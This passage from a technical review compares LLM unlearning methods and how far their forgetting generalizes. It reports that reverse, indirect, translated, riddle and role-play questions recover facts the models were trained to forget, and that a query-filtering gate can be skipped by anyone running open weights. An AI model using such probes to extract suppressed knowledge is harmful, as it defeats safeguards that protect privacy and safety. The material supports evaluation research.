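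| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 92 → 36 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

In the last column, most of NPO's and PDU's improvement with better data comes from the reverse questions. The number of the 25 facts revealed through reverse questions fell from 23 to zero for NPO and from 23 to six for PDU. Without those questions in the test, NPO would have improved from 28 to 12 percent and PDU only from 24 to 20 percent.

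SUITE's training set contains reverse questions, so this is mainly evidence that models forget when asked the kinds of question they were trained on. The test requires some generalization, because a different language model wrote the test versions. But nearly all the reverse questions have the answer "Challenger", and a model could pass by learning to withhold that name. Asking which shuttle took Sally Ride into space in 1983 would be a simple check, since the answer is also Challenger but the fact is unrelated to the disaster.

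The indirect questions better measure how far the forgetting spreads, because no model trained on them. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the number of facts that only an indirect question revealed. After SUITE training, this number fell for all four methods, but by only one to four facts: from three to one for NPO, from three to two for PDU, from three to zero for GradDiff and from 19 to 15 for RMU.

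Each fact accounts for four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. GradDiff's overall improvement from 16 to 4 percent is a drop from four leaked facts to one. If five leaks were divided at random between the two runs, the split would be at least that uneven about 35 percent of the time.

RMU is the exception to the claim that models forget facts when asked the kinds of question used in unlearning. After RMU training that included reverse questions, the model still revealed 24 of the 25 facts in answer to them. When Peleg and colleagues raised RMU's learning rate tenfold, the model still revealed 76 percent of the facts overall, although its MMLU score had dropped to 23.5 percent, below chance.

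### How much of the gain comes from the forget set?

The two training sets differ in their retain questions as well as their forget questions. The researchers chose the settings for the SUITE runs using scores that included the reverse and indirect test questions, but they used direct questions for the narrow runs. The narrow runs made 10 passes through the data, compared with the standard 20 elsewhere in the study.

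In the published search over settings, models unlearned with NPO on SUITE's data revealed between 4 and 44 percent of the facts across seven settings, and never more than 8 percent through reverse questions. These rates are all far below the 92 percent revealed after narrow training, so the choice of setting can't explain NPO's improvement.

The other gains are less certain because the results vary with the weight on the retain set. At PDU's chosen learning rate, changing only that weight moved the share of facts the model revealed from 36 to 64 percent. The same kind of change moved GradDiff's share between zero and 68 percent. RMU's fall from 80 to 68 percent on direct and indirect questions is no larger than the spread among its three retain weights, which gave 68, 76 and 80 percent.

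Pairing each forget question with a retain question in the same format also accounts for part of the gain, even though it adds no new kind of question about the disaster. The next table compares the share of facts revealed by at least one question, with and without this pairing.

| Method | Narrow data | SUITE data, unpaired | SUITE data, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| NPO | 96 | 28 | 12 |
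| PDU | 92 | 72 | 36 |
| JensUn | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For NPO, the new data accounted for most of the drop in leakage, even without pairing. For PDU, pairing reduced leakage by 36 points and the other changes by only 20. GradDiff did worse on the unpaired SUITE data than on the narrow data, probably because its learning rate was ten times lower.

Peleg and colleagues' data ablations remove parts of the retain set but never the reverse questions from the forget set. Two more runs per method would show which set is responsible for the difference in leakage. One would use the narrow forget set with SUITE's retain set, and the other would use SUITE's forget set with the retain set originally paired with the narrow one. If NPO still leaked about 92 percent through reverse questions in the first run and almost nothing in the second, the forget set would be responsible.

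### Other topics and larger models

The researchers also unlearned all four SUITE topics in three models, either one topic after another or all at once. No matching runs used narrow data, so these results can show whether broad data are enough but not how much they help. The table gives the percentage of facts that at least one question revealed, averaged over the topics.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, in turn | Llama-3.2-3B, at once | Ministral-3-3B, in turn | Ministral-3-3B, at once | Qwen3.5-9B, in turn | Qwen3.5-9B, at once |
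|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 95 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| GradDiff | 38 | 38 | 6 | 36 | 61 | 53 |
| NPO | 29 | 35 | 36 | 62 | 5 | 43 |
| PDU | 33 | 62 | 15 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| JensUn | 14 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

With the same kind of training data, NPO left between 5 and 62 percent of the facts accessible. It did best on Qwen, but it also badly damaged that model. Accuracy on the retain questions fell from 52.0 to 30.4 percent, and general answer quality scored 12.5, where 50 means parity with the original model. PDU left 3 percent of the facts accessible on Qwen, with similar damage.

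Including reverse questions in the forget set does not always stop a model from answering them correctly. When the Llama model unlearned all four topics at once, GradDiff, NPO and PDU each left 92 percent of the facts about the Salem witch trials accessible through reverse questions, compared with 96 percent before unlearning. In the same run, NPO left no facts about Steve Jobs's illness or Britney Spears's conservatorship accessible this way. One possible reason is that the retain set for the Salem topic includes questions about other places called Salem and about the 1914 Salem fire. Having to keep answering "Salem" to those questions may make it harder for the model to suppress that answer.

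Indirect questions still drew out facts that direct ones missed. After the Llama model had unlearned the topics one after another with PDU, it revealed no facts when asked directly, but 20 percent once the test included indirect questions. The share rose from 5 to 12 percent with NPO and from 6 to 13 percent with GradDiff. In the original model, it rose only from 71 to 74 percent, so unlearning had suppressed answers to the familiar direct questions more than to the unfamiliar indirect ones.

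Peleg and colleagues also disguised the direct questions in ways that no training question used: they translated them into French and Spanish, scrambled the word order, replaced letters with digits, and posed them as riddles or as part of a role-play. After the topics were unlearned one after another, the GradDiff model revealed 10 percent of the facts under these disguises and 6 percent under plain direct questions. For the NPO model, the figures were 3 and 5 percent. Adding the disguised questions to the full test raised the total share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points for any model. Unlearning with varied training data therefore seems to generalize well to odd versions of a trained question, but generalizing to questions that need an extra step of reasoning is harder.

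Mixing formats doesn't always work even for ordinary questions, as Paul and colleagues' GradDiff runs on scientific claims showed.

### Vague answers, noise and paraphrase pairs

Some methods build the variety into the training procedure. ReLearn, from Xu and colleagues, trains on rewritten versions of the forget questions, never the originals. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrites each question by changing the phrasing, adding a situation or noise, or altering what the question asks for. For example, "What is your email?" can become "What are the different parts of your email address?". DeepSeek-V3 also writes a relevant but deliberately vague answer, such as that fans can reach an invented person through "conventional electronic communication channels". Some of these answers then become unfinished sentences for the model being trained to complete, which is meant to keep what it learns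 from being limited to the question-and-answer format.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with TOFU and with KnowUnDo, a dataset of sensitive details that GPT-4 generated. An answer counted as forgotten if it left out most of the key names and details or contradicted the correct answer. In the table, NPO includes training on the retain set.

| Model | KnowUnDo, forgotten | KnowUnDo, retained | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, retained |
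|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

ReLearn forgot less than NPO but retained far more knowledge. NPO's near-perfect forgetting scores partly result from broken output. GPT-4o rated the fluency of NPO's answers to the forget questions at 1.12 out of 5 on KnowUnDo and 1.25 on TOFU, compared with 4.94 and 4.76 for ReLearn's answers.

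ReLearn was tested only on questions it had not trained on. KnowUnDo has a separate test set, and the TOFU test used the original questions, which only the competing methods had trained on. But these were ordinary questions of the same general kind as ReLearn's training paraphrases, so the results show that its forgetting extends to new wordings but provide little evidence about unfamiliar formats. They also don't isolate the effect of variety, because ReLearn trains the model toward a new answer instead of suppressing the old one. Training on vague answers to the original questions alone would separate the two effects.

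In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, a forget set with only one wording. Each target was a question and answer about a harmful subject, such as sabotaging a car's brakes, and they made 50 similar versions of it. They fine-tuned small language models on all the versions, then used eight methods to unlearn only the target.

On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the answers to the similar questions still overlapped with the correct ones more than they had before fine-tuning, except with one method that had destroyed the model's basic ability to answer. In another experiment, the models had trained only on the targets, so the similar questions were worded in ways the models had not seen at any stage. The models could still answer those questions too.

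The experiment with similar versions in the training data is harsher than it may appear. By the paper's definitions, those versions belong to the data the model should keep, and six of the eight methods include a term that preserves behavior on the remaining data. If that data included the similar versions, those six methods were training the model to remember what it was supposed to forget. Retraining from scratch without the target would also leave the similar versions in place, as the team found with image models. Much of this failure therefore comes from drawing the forget set too narrowly, and a better unlearning method wouldn't fix it.

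For image models, Xu, Zhang and colleagues expand the forget set with the training images most similar to it. For language models, they add random noise to the model's internal representation of the target text during unlearning. The noise is an easy substitute for paraphrases because it makes the model unlearn a small region around the text instead of a single point, though it may not resemble any real rewording. They report that these changes consistently improved on the unmodified methods.

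Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, use paraphrases differently. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning objective that makes the model represent a forget text and its paraphrase alike, and both unlike the retain texts. With z for the average internal representation of a text, z⁺ for that of its paraphrase, z⁻ for that of a retain text, s for similarity and τ for a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds, each term of the loss is proportional to

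$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(z, z^{+}) - s(z, z^{-})}{\tau}\right)$$

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the two versions of the forget text are much closer to each other than to the retain text. If a model processes two wordings more similarly, their gradients should also align better, which would increase s in the formula for paraphrases.

CLReg improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark that Tang and Khanna tried, on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. SimNPO's score rose from 0.774 to 0.813 on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GradDiff's rose from 0.411 to 0.738 on the MUSE books. These scores come from standard benchmarks, not a probe set of unseen question types. The gains could also come mostly from pushing forget and retain texts apart rather than from the paraphrases. When no paraphrase is available, CLReg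 uses two randomly altered copies of the same text, so comparing results with and without paraphrases would measure what rewording adds.

### Asking the model what it knows

A developer who writes the forget set from documents may include facts that the model never learned and miss facts that it did. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes BiForget, which generates the forget set using the model being unlearned. For a whole subject, it starts from a few seed terms to collect material on the subject's people, places and ideas, then uses adversarial prompts to elicit knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. For a single statement, it has the model restate the information in many ways. It varies the sampling randomness and stops when new texts add little variety.

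Building the forget set from text the model itself writes about a subject should keep out most facts it never learned, which did extra damage in Kim and colleagues' test. But the model can make things up, so the text still needs checking. It can also miss the facts that are hardest to elicit, which may be the ones that later leak under an unusual question.

BiForget evaluates its data on relevance, diversity and efficiency. These are properties of the texts, and a model that has been trained to forget a diverse set of texts can still answer in a format that none of them uses. The evidence for RULE, which trains on the model's own leaked answers, has a similar limit because it comes from many answers to one question rather than many questions about one fact.

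### When a small sample does as well as the whole

A tiny forget set can sometimes be enough, which is surprising if variety matters so much. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that unlearning on WMDP and MUSE works even with very little of the forget data. (A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.) The effect held for both NPO and RMU, even when the data was selected at random.

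This is compatible with the SUITE results, because SUITE's reverse questions were a new kind of example. A random sample of biology papers contains the same kind of text as the full collection, so the rest of the collection only adds more of it. In the formula for paraphrases, most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen examples.

Still, the coreset effect could mean that forgetting spreads well, or only that the benchmark repeats itself. Suppose a developer keeps a random fraction f of the documents, and a given fact appears in m of them. For a large collection, the chance that the sample includes the fact at least once is about

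$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

A random sample of 5 percent of the documents has a 5 percent chance of including a fact that appears in one document, a 64 percent chance if the fact appears in 20, and a 95 percent chance if it appears in 60. If most tested facts are common, the small sample covers nearly the same knowledge as the full set, so its success is not evidence that forgetting spreads from one fact to another.

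Generalization is the better explanation if the model also forgets facts that appear only in the omitted documents. That would be desirable on WMDP but less so for a developer who has to remove one person's records, because the model could also forget other people's.

The paper's own explanation suggests a third possibility, that models learn to react to a small vocabulary, as happened with RMU and "Challenger", because keywords taken from the forget set account for much of the unlearning effect. This can look like broad forgetting until a question avoids the keywords.

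To tell these explanations apart, researchers could unlearn a small random sample, then test the model on facts in the sample, facts found only in the omitted texts, and nearby facts it should keep. They would ask about each with and without the keywords. If the model forgets only facts in the sample, that would point to repetition in the full set. If it loses facts from the omitted texts only when the question contains a keyword, it has learned a filter. If it loses the nearby facts too, the unlearning has done general damage.

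### What a varied forget set costs

Writing the texts takes fairly little compute. For KnowUnDo, ReLearn used about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens, and producing the data and training the model took four hours in total. With SUITE, training on one topic took about 90 minutes on a cluster of A100 GPUs, and testing took another 45 minutes. The search for good settings on the Llama model took much longer, at 96 hours. A developer who changes the forget set may have to repeat part of that search, because the best learning rate depends on the data and changed tenfold for GradDiff.

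Errors in generated text can be more serious than the computing bill. A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning trains the model to forget something else, which may be true and worth keeping. With ReLearn, a replacement answer could also contain a new private detail. Xu and colleagues have a language model check every replacement answer and rewrite those that fail. Checking by hand, as Peleg and colleagues did, is practical for 25 facts per topic but much less so for a field of biology.

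A more varied forget set can also make the model lose other knowledge, though it doesn't always. ReLearn reduced retained knowledge on KnowUnDo from 0.98 to 0.74, although the model's output stayed fluent. SUITE's broad data mostly improved retention, but SUITE broadened the retain set along with the forget set. Retention could be worse if a developer adds reverse questions about a disaster to the forget set without adding harmless questions with the same answer to the retain set.

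A more varied forget set also makes it harder to test how far the forgetting spreads. Once reverse questions are in the forget set, success on them shows only that the model has learned from its training examples, so researchers need another kind of question to measure the spread. A developer who also trained on indirect questions would probably lower the leak rate but would lose the most informative test of whether the forgetting had spread.

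## Which unlearning objectives generalize best to unseen wording and formats?

Methods that train on the same forget set can differ greatly in how far their forgetting extends. When trained on SUITE's data about the Challenger disaster, a model revealed only one of the 25 facts with GradDiff but all 25 with RMU. This is partly because the objectives change different things in the model. Some lower the probability of the answer, some teach a fixed reply, and others redirect the activations that lead to the answer. Another group of methods leaves the model unchanged and tries to recognize forbidden questions before the model answers them.

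### Lowering the probability of the answer

The descendants of gradient ascent differ mainly in when they stop pushing. NPO eases off once an answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model. SimNPO drops that comparison, which Tang and Khanna describe as a bias toward examples that are easy to forget, and uses only the answer's current probability, adjusted for length. In its basic form it minimizes

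$$L_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, E_F\left[\log\left(1 + \pi(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. WGA, the weighted form of gradient ascent, applies a brake to each token separately. With pᵢ for the current probability of token i, it minimizes

$$L_{WGA} = E_F\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \log p_i\right]$$

and treats the factor in front of each logarithm as a weight. If α is 1, a token whose probability has fallen to 1 percent gets a hundredth of the full weight.

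PDU sets a limit ε on the retain loss and then forgets as much as it can within that limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a penalty whose weight changes during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L_F(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_R(\theta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The weight λ grows while the model does worse on the retain set than the limit allows, and shrinks while it does better than the limit requires.

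None of these brakes depends on questions outside the training data, so forgetting should carry over to other questions only as far as their gradients align with those of the training data. SUITE tests this broadly. Peleg and colleagues tried ten methods on the Challenger topic, with five to seven settings each. The table shows the seven that work by lowering the probability of the answer, each at the setting where the model revealed the fewest facts. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the target tokens score lower, and SatImp changes how much weight each example gets. An answer quality of 50 means the answers are as good as the original model's.

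| Method | Facts revealed (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 51.1 | 50 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| NPO | 4 | 29.4 | 9.4 |
| PDU | 16 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| WGA | 44 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| SimNPO | 60 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| UNDIAL | 68 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| SatImp | 76 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

GradDiff, the crudest method in the table, was the only one that suppressed every fact, and the model could still write. NPO came close, but only at a setting that ruined the model's answers. Surprisingly, the SimNPO model revealed between 56 and 80 percent of the facts through reverse questions at every setting, even though its training data included such questions, so part of SimNPO's poor score comes from a question type it had trained on.

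GradDiff damages the model more than the results on this single topic show. On the narrower training data, it halved the model's retain accuracy, and when the model unlearned four topics in turn, most of its answers to forget questions were gibberish.

### Pushing down the model's own likely answers

The squeezing effect moves probability from the exact target answer to other likely answers, often rewordings. Li, Wang and colleagues propose two bootstrapping losses that also lower the probability of these other answers. They call the model's most likely answers its *beliefs*.

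At each position, ordinary gradient ascent targets only the forget answer's next token for suppression. BS-T replaces this target with a mixture of that token and the model's own high-probability predictions. BS-S samples complete answers in which the model has high confidence and adds them to the data to be unlearned.

In the earlier squeezing example, paraphrases held 70 percent of the probability outside the exact answer, and the chance of a leak was 0.715. If bootstrapping cut that share to 10 percent, the chance of a leak would fall to 0.145, even though the exact answer would be as likely as before.

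Li, Wang and colleagues report that both losses balanced forgetting and retention better than the best existing methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. However, BS-S generates its extra answers from the forget prompts, so it improves forgetting only indirectly when a question takes a new form. The method could also suppress too much, because the most likely tokens in an answer include ordinary words that the model needs in all kinds of text.

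### Teaching one reply

Refusal training could generalize further than gradient ascent because it uses the same target for every forget question. Gradient ascent on "73 seconds" and on "Concord High School" pushes down different tokens, whereas refusal training pushes up the same opening word each time. The gradients for different questions should therefore have more in common, and the effect should carry over more strongly to new questions about the topic. For the same reason, refusals can spread to questions the model should answer.

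JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, keeps the fixed reply but replaces the loss. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$JS(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), whereas the more common Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can become infinitely large. For each forget question, JensUn reduces the divergence between the model's output and a fixed string such as "No idea". For each retain question, it reduces the divergence between the model's output and the original model's output.

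One can work out what the bound does to training. Suppose the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of p. Ordinary refusal training raises that word's score with a force of 1 − p. Under JensUn the force is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

When the refusal's probability p is 0.01, the gradient is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for ordinary refusal training. It peaks at about 0.15, when p is close to 0.3, and fades as the refusal becomes certain. Singh and colleagues say these small, well-behaved gradients let them train for longer without damaging the model. The retain term also helps, since it starts at zero and grows only as the model drifts from the original.

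The weak early push may also make JensUn sensitive to its settings. On the Challenger topic, it left 96 percent of the facts accessible at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and none at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

JensUn's loss covers only its two-word target, so it does little to control what the model writes after those words. When asked which 2007 incident came to define Britney Spears's crisis, the unlearned model replied with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". After the model had unlearned four topics in turn, 77 percent of its answers to forget questions were gibberish.

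JensUn++, by Peleg and colleagues, tries to fix this by training a complete refusal in the model's own style. To find one, they asked each model about things that don't exist, such as the currency of "Thalvoria", and borrowed its reply. Besides pairing forget and retain questions by format, they made three changes to the training:

- Half of the loss goes on the first token of the reply, because a model that has started to refuse seldom turns back.
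- Half of the forget examples use delayed refusals, which start after a prefix of the true answer. The prefix has i tokens with a probability proportional to 1/i. For a three-token answer, this gives chances of 27, 14 and 9 percent for prefixes of one, two and three tokens.
- A factor α rescales the forget loss so that neither loss dominates.

The factor is the ratio of the sizes of the two gradients, measured at the model's output scores:

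$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_R \rVert}{\lVert g_F \rVert + \epsilon}$$

If the retain gradient has size 0.02 and the forget gradient 0.10, α is about 0.2, so the two have equal influence before the fixed weights apply. Later, once the model refuses nearly every forget question and the forget gradient has shrunk, α rises above 1 so that the forget gradient still influences training. Without this balancing, JensUn++ failed to remove the facts at its usual learning rate.

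The delayed refusals contribute most to generalization. Without them, the model leaked nearly half of the facts even though the training loss had fallen below 10⁻⁶.

JensUn and JensUn++ prevented every leak through indirect questions on the Challenger topic, even after training on direct questions alone. This is the best evidence that training a model to give a fixed reply can generalize to an unseen kind of question. But SUITE's questions all require a short written answer, so they don't test whether JensUn++ would also refuse to pick the letter next to "73 seconds" in a multiple-choice question, the format where refusal training did worst in the ORT tests.

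The facts also remain in the model to some extent. After further training on harmless data, the JensUn++ model went from revealing none of the Challenger facts to revealing 16 percent. It revealed 48 percent after the same training when the refusal began directly with "I" instead of with "Unfortunately,".

### Redirecting a concept

If a model uses the same internal representation of a person to answer every question about them, changing that representation should affect all the answers. ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection), from Ye and colleagues, edits the representation directly, without training. RMU also changes activations, but it learns from particular texts which activations to scramble, and in SUITE it learned to react to the word "Challenger".

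ROCR's edit relies on a finding from interpretability research that a model gathers information about a person at the last token of the person's name. At that token, the MLP block in each layer turns an activation vector k into an output Wk, where W is a parameter matrix. ROCR changes W in one layer so that one person's name produces the representation of another person.

To make a model forget Stephen King by treating him as Donald Trump, ROCR first runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activations into a vector k_f. It does the same for the hidden states of the two names, h_f for King and h_t for Trump. The output for King should then shift by R = h_t − h_f. To protect everything else, ROCR collects activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and computes a projection P that removes the directions those activations use. Ye and colleagues give the resulting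 change to W as a matrix formula, which simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{R\, k_f^{\top} P}{1 + k_f^{\top} P\, k_f}$$

This has rank one, meaning that it can move outputs only along the single direction R. For any activation k′, the output changes by

$$\Delta k' = R \cdot \frac{k_f^{\top} P\, k'}{1 + k_f^{\top} P\, k_f}$$

Under this formula, the edit applies nearly the full shift to any text that activates the block as King's name does, regardless of the surrounding question. It applies no shift when the text's activation has no overlap with k_f after the projection.

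The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B on ORT, the benchmark with four formats. Each cell shows the relative fall in the probability of the right answer, in percent, first for questions about the target and then for questions the model should still answer.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
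| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| ROCR | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 25 / 3 | 29 / 2 |

ROCR removed the most knowledge about the targets in every format and did the least damage in nearly all of them. Refusal training lowered the probability of right answers to plain questions by 58 percent for the targets but also by 48 percent for everyone else, so it had mostly taught the model to decline questions of that type. In line with this, Ye and colleagues found that refusal training and DPO hardly affected scores on two general multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers.

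Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should be independent of form, but ROCR's effect on multiple choice is only about a third of its effect on plain questions. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap, because the 25 percent drop on multiple choice removes 38 percent of the model's advantage over chance. The same correction gives 31 percent for GA, the method ROCR is meant to replace, so ROCR is only modestly better on multiple choice. ROCR did worse on Mistral in all four formats, with drops of 59, 45, 19 and 22 percent. NPO scored higher on Mistral's fill-in-the-blank and spelled-out questions, but it also cut the answers to be kept by 32 and 72 percent in those formats.

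ORT may also overstate how well ROCR generalizes, because all the questions that Ye and colleagues print include the person's name. ROCR's update does not act on a question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?", where the name is the answer. The obvious next test would be reverse and indirect questions, which exposed weaknesses in RMU in SUITE.

The replies are fluent because the model draws on real knowledge about someone else. When asked for King's first novel, it named Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, and it said King's family settled in Queens when he was 11. Someone who had asked a company to erase their personal data might object to a model that confidently attributes another person's life to them. Redirecting the name to random noise avoids this but worked slightly less well. Redirecting it toward a refusal did better on some formats, but its results varied more from one to another.

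### Separating forget texts from retain texts

CLReg, Tang and Khanna's contrastive term, also acts on internal representations, and one experiment shows that separating forget texts from retain texts first makes later unlearning more effective. Tang and Khanna trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for five epochs using only the contrastive term and the retain loss, then ran ordinary SimNPO for ten epochs. The overall unlearning score was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for fifteen epochs of SimNPO alone.

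They also tested how easily the knowledge came back by training unlearned models on 40 of the forget examples. SimNPO without CLReg closed 53 percent of the gap to the fully informed model within 32 steps. CLReg slowed the recovery for SimNPO and GradDiff but not for NPO, which hardly recovered with or without it. These results concern how deeply the models forgot, and they give only indirect evidence about unseen wording because the tests didn't put the questions in another form.

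### Recognizing the question

A model whose parameters never change can't over-forget, except when something refuses on its behalf. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, put a small sentence encoder in front of the language model. The encoder turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. When a forget request arrives, the system stores its vector. When a user asks something, the system compares the question p with every stored request f and refuses if

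$$\max_i \cos\big(U(p),\, U(f_i)\big) \ge \delta$$

where U is the encoder and δ a threshold. Otherwise the unchanged model answers. Processing a new request takes a single pass through the encoder.

The quality of the encoder determines everything, so Bae and colleagues train it for this purpose before any request exists. They take questions from a general dataset and have a language model write a paraphrase of each, along with a contrasting question that shares most of its words but means something else. With d for the distance between two vectors, and y equal to 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a contrasting question, each pair contributes

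$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\, m-d)^2\right]$$

This pulls paraphrases together and pushes contrasting questions apart until they are a distance m apart. The tests also use paraphrases, since a threshold of 1 would catch every exact copy of a stored question. Bae and colleagues report that their method forgets more effectively than existing methods and preserves other knowledge almost perfectly, including when requests arrive over several stages.

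The gate is trained not to block questions that resemble a stored request but have different answers, and this may make it miss other ways of getting the same information. For example, the stored request might be "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?". The reverse question, "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?", shares most of those words but has a different answer, so it resembles the contrasting questions that the encoder learns to push away. A developer could store the reverse question too, but only if they thought of it. The gate might also miss a broad request to describe the disaster, and the model could include the figure in its answer. Someone could also ask for the times of liftoff and breakup and subtract.

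Turani and colleagues' gated activation redirection rotates the model's activations when a question resembles the forget set. It relies on an encoder in the same way, so if the encoder misses a question, the model answers as it would without unlearning.

Neither approach removes knowledge from the model. Both suit a company that controls every request to its model, but they don't protect a model whose parameters are public, because anyone who runs it can leave out the gate. Bae and colleagues accept this and call their goal *behavioral* unlearning, which means the system must not output the information but the model may still hold it. That goal fits the no-reveal standard, but it is a poor match for a legal request for erasure because the data's influence on the parameters is unchanged.

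### The same objectives on other benchmarks

The next table gives the overall unlearning scores that Tang and Khanna report for six methods without their contrastive term. The scores combine forgetting with retained knowledge, and higher is better.

| Method | TOFU, 8B model | TOFU, 3B model | MUSE, books | MUSE, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.411 | 0.476 |
| NPO | 0.742 | 0.686 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
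| SimNPO | 0.774 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.461 |
| PDU | 0.702 | 0.646 | 0.616 | 0.479 |
| UNDIAL | 0.701 | 0.617 | 0.361 | 0.507 |
| RMU | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.506 |

SimNPO ranks first in three columns and last in the fourth. Its score for forgetting alone was 0.94 on the books but 0.45 on the news articles, so it had forgotten much less of the news by the time training stopped.

SimNPO's lead also disappears when the test uses new kinds of questions. In SUITE, the lowest share of facts a model revealed was 0 percent for GradDiff, 60 percent for SimNPO and 76 percent for RMU. Skow and colleagues found the same order in their cross-lingual tests when both question and answer were in a new language. Neither team invented any of the three methods, and their tests have little in common, so their agreement is some evidence for this ranking.

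GradDiff's forgetting therefore generalizes most widely of the three, although GradDiff comes last on TOFU with the larger model. These results are compatible because the TOFU score includes retained knowledge, where GradDiff did worst of the six, and doesn't measure whether forgetting extends to unfamiliar kinds of questions. However, the score doesn't penalize excessive forgetting, because any method that goes beyond the retain-only model gets full marks for forgetting.

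RMU's results also depend on the type of question. It fails on SUITE's reverse questions but is competitive on WMDP, where the multiple-choice questions contain the technical terms that trigger its scrambling.

### Why the rankings change

Tang and Khanna trained every method for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and tuned each method's other settings. In SUITE, the best learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for RMU and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for GradDiff, a 60-fold difference. These rates don't transfer exactly because batch sizes and data differ between the studies, but a single rate is likely to suit some methods much better than others.

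Running unlearning for longer can matter as much as changing the method. When Tang and Khanna extended SimNPO from ten epochs to fifteen, its score rose from 0.688 to 0.734. That gain is larger than SimNPO's 0.04 lead over NPO after ten epochs in the same experiment. Starting from a different copy of the fine-tuned model also lowered SimNPO's score from 0.713 to 0.688. Skow and colleagues stop every method at the same level of forgetting, which removes much of this problem, but few studies do this.

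Changing the weight on the retain set can also reverse a result. After unlearning with JensUn, Qwen3.5-9B revealed none of the Challenger facts when the retain weight was 1, but 88 percent of them when it was 2.

Researchers must also decide which setting counts as best, since less leakage usually means more damage to the model. Peleg and colleagues looked for settings with an answer quality of at least 40. For PDU, they chose a learning rate at which the model leaked 36 percent of the facts and scored 39.9 for quality. A slightly higher rate cut leakage to 20 percent, but quality fell to 21.5. Someone removing weapon instructions might choose the higher rate, while someone running a public chatbot might choose the lower one, and PDU's rank would depend on that choice.

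Most of the winning results in this literature come from the winning method's own inventors. JensUn came first in the paper that introduced it, with a worst-case score of zero on the Lesser-Known Facts dataset. The same laboratory then built SUITE, a harder test, and used it to compare the unchanged JensUn with its newer method, JensUn++. After unlearning four topics, models revealed 14 percent of the facts with JensUn and 3 percent with JensUn++. ROCR and CLReg also won in their inventors' own experiments.

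This can happen without bad faith, because inventors know how to tune their own method and tend to build tests around the weakness it fixes. Peleg and colleagues checked for one possible source of bias by comparing their judge with human readers. On answer quality, the judge was too harsh on their own method, JensUn++, and too lenient on PDU. However, they tuned all ten methods on one topic and one model, then tested only the best five on other topics and models.

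Independent comparisons from 2026 cover mostly older objectives. Skow and colleagues tested SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU. Tang and Khanna tested six methods developed by others, though as baselines for CLReg. Neither study includes JensUn++, ROCR or CURaTE, so claims that the newest methods generalize widely are based on their inventors' own tests.
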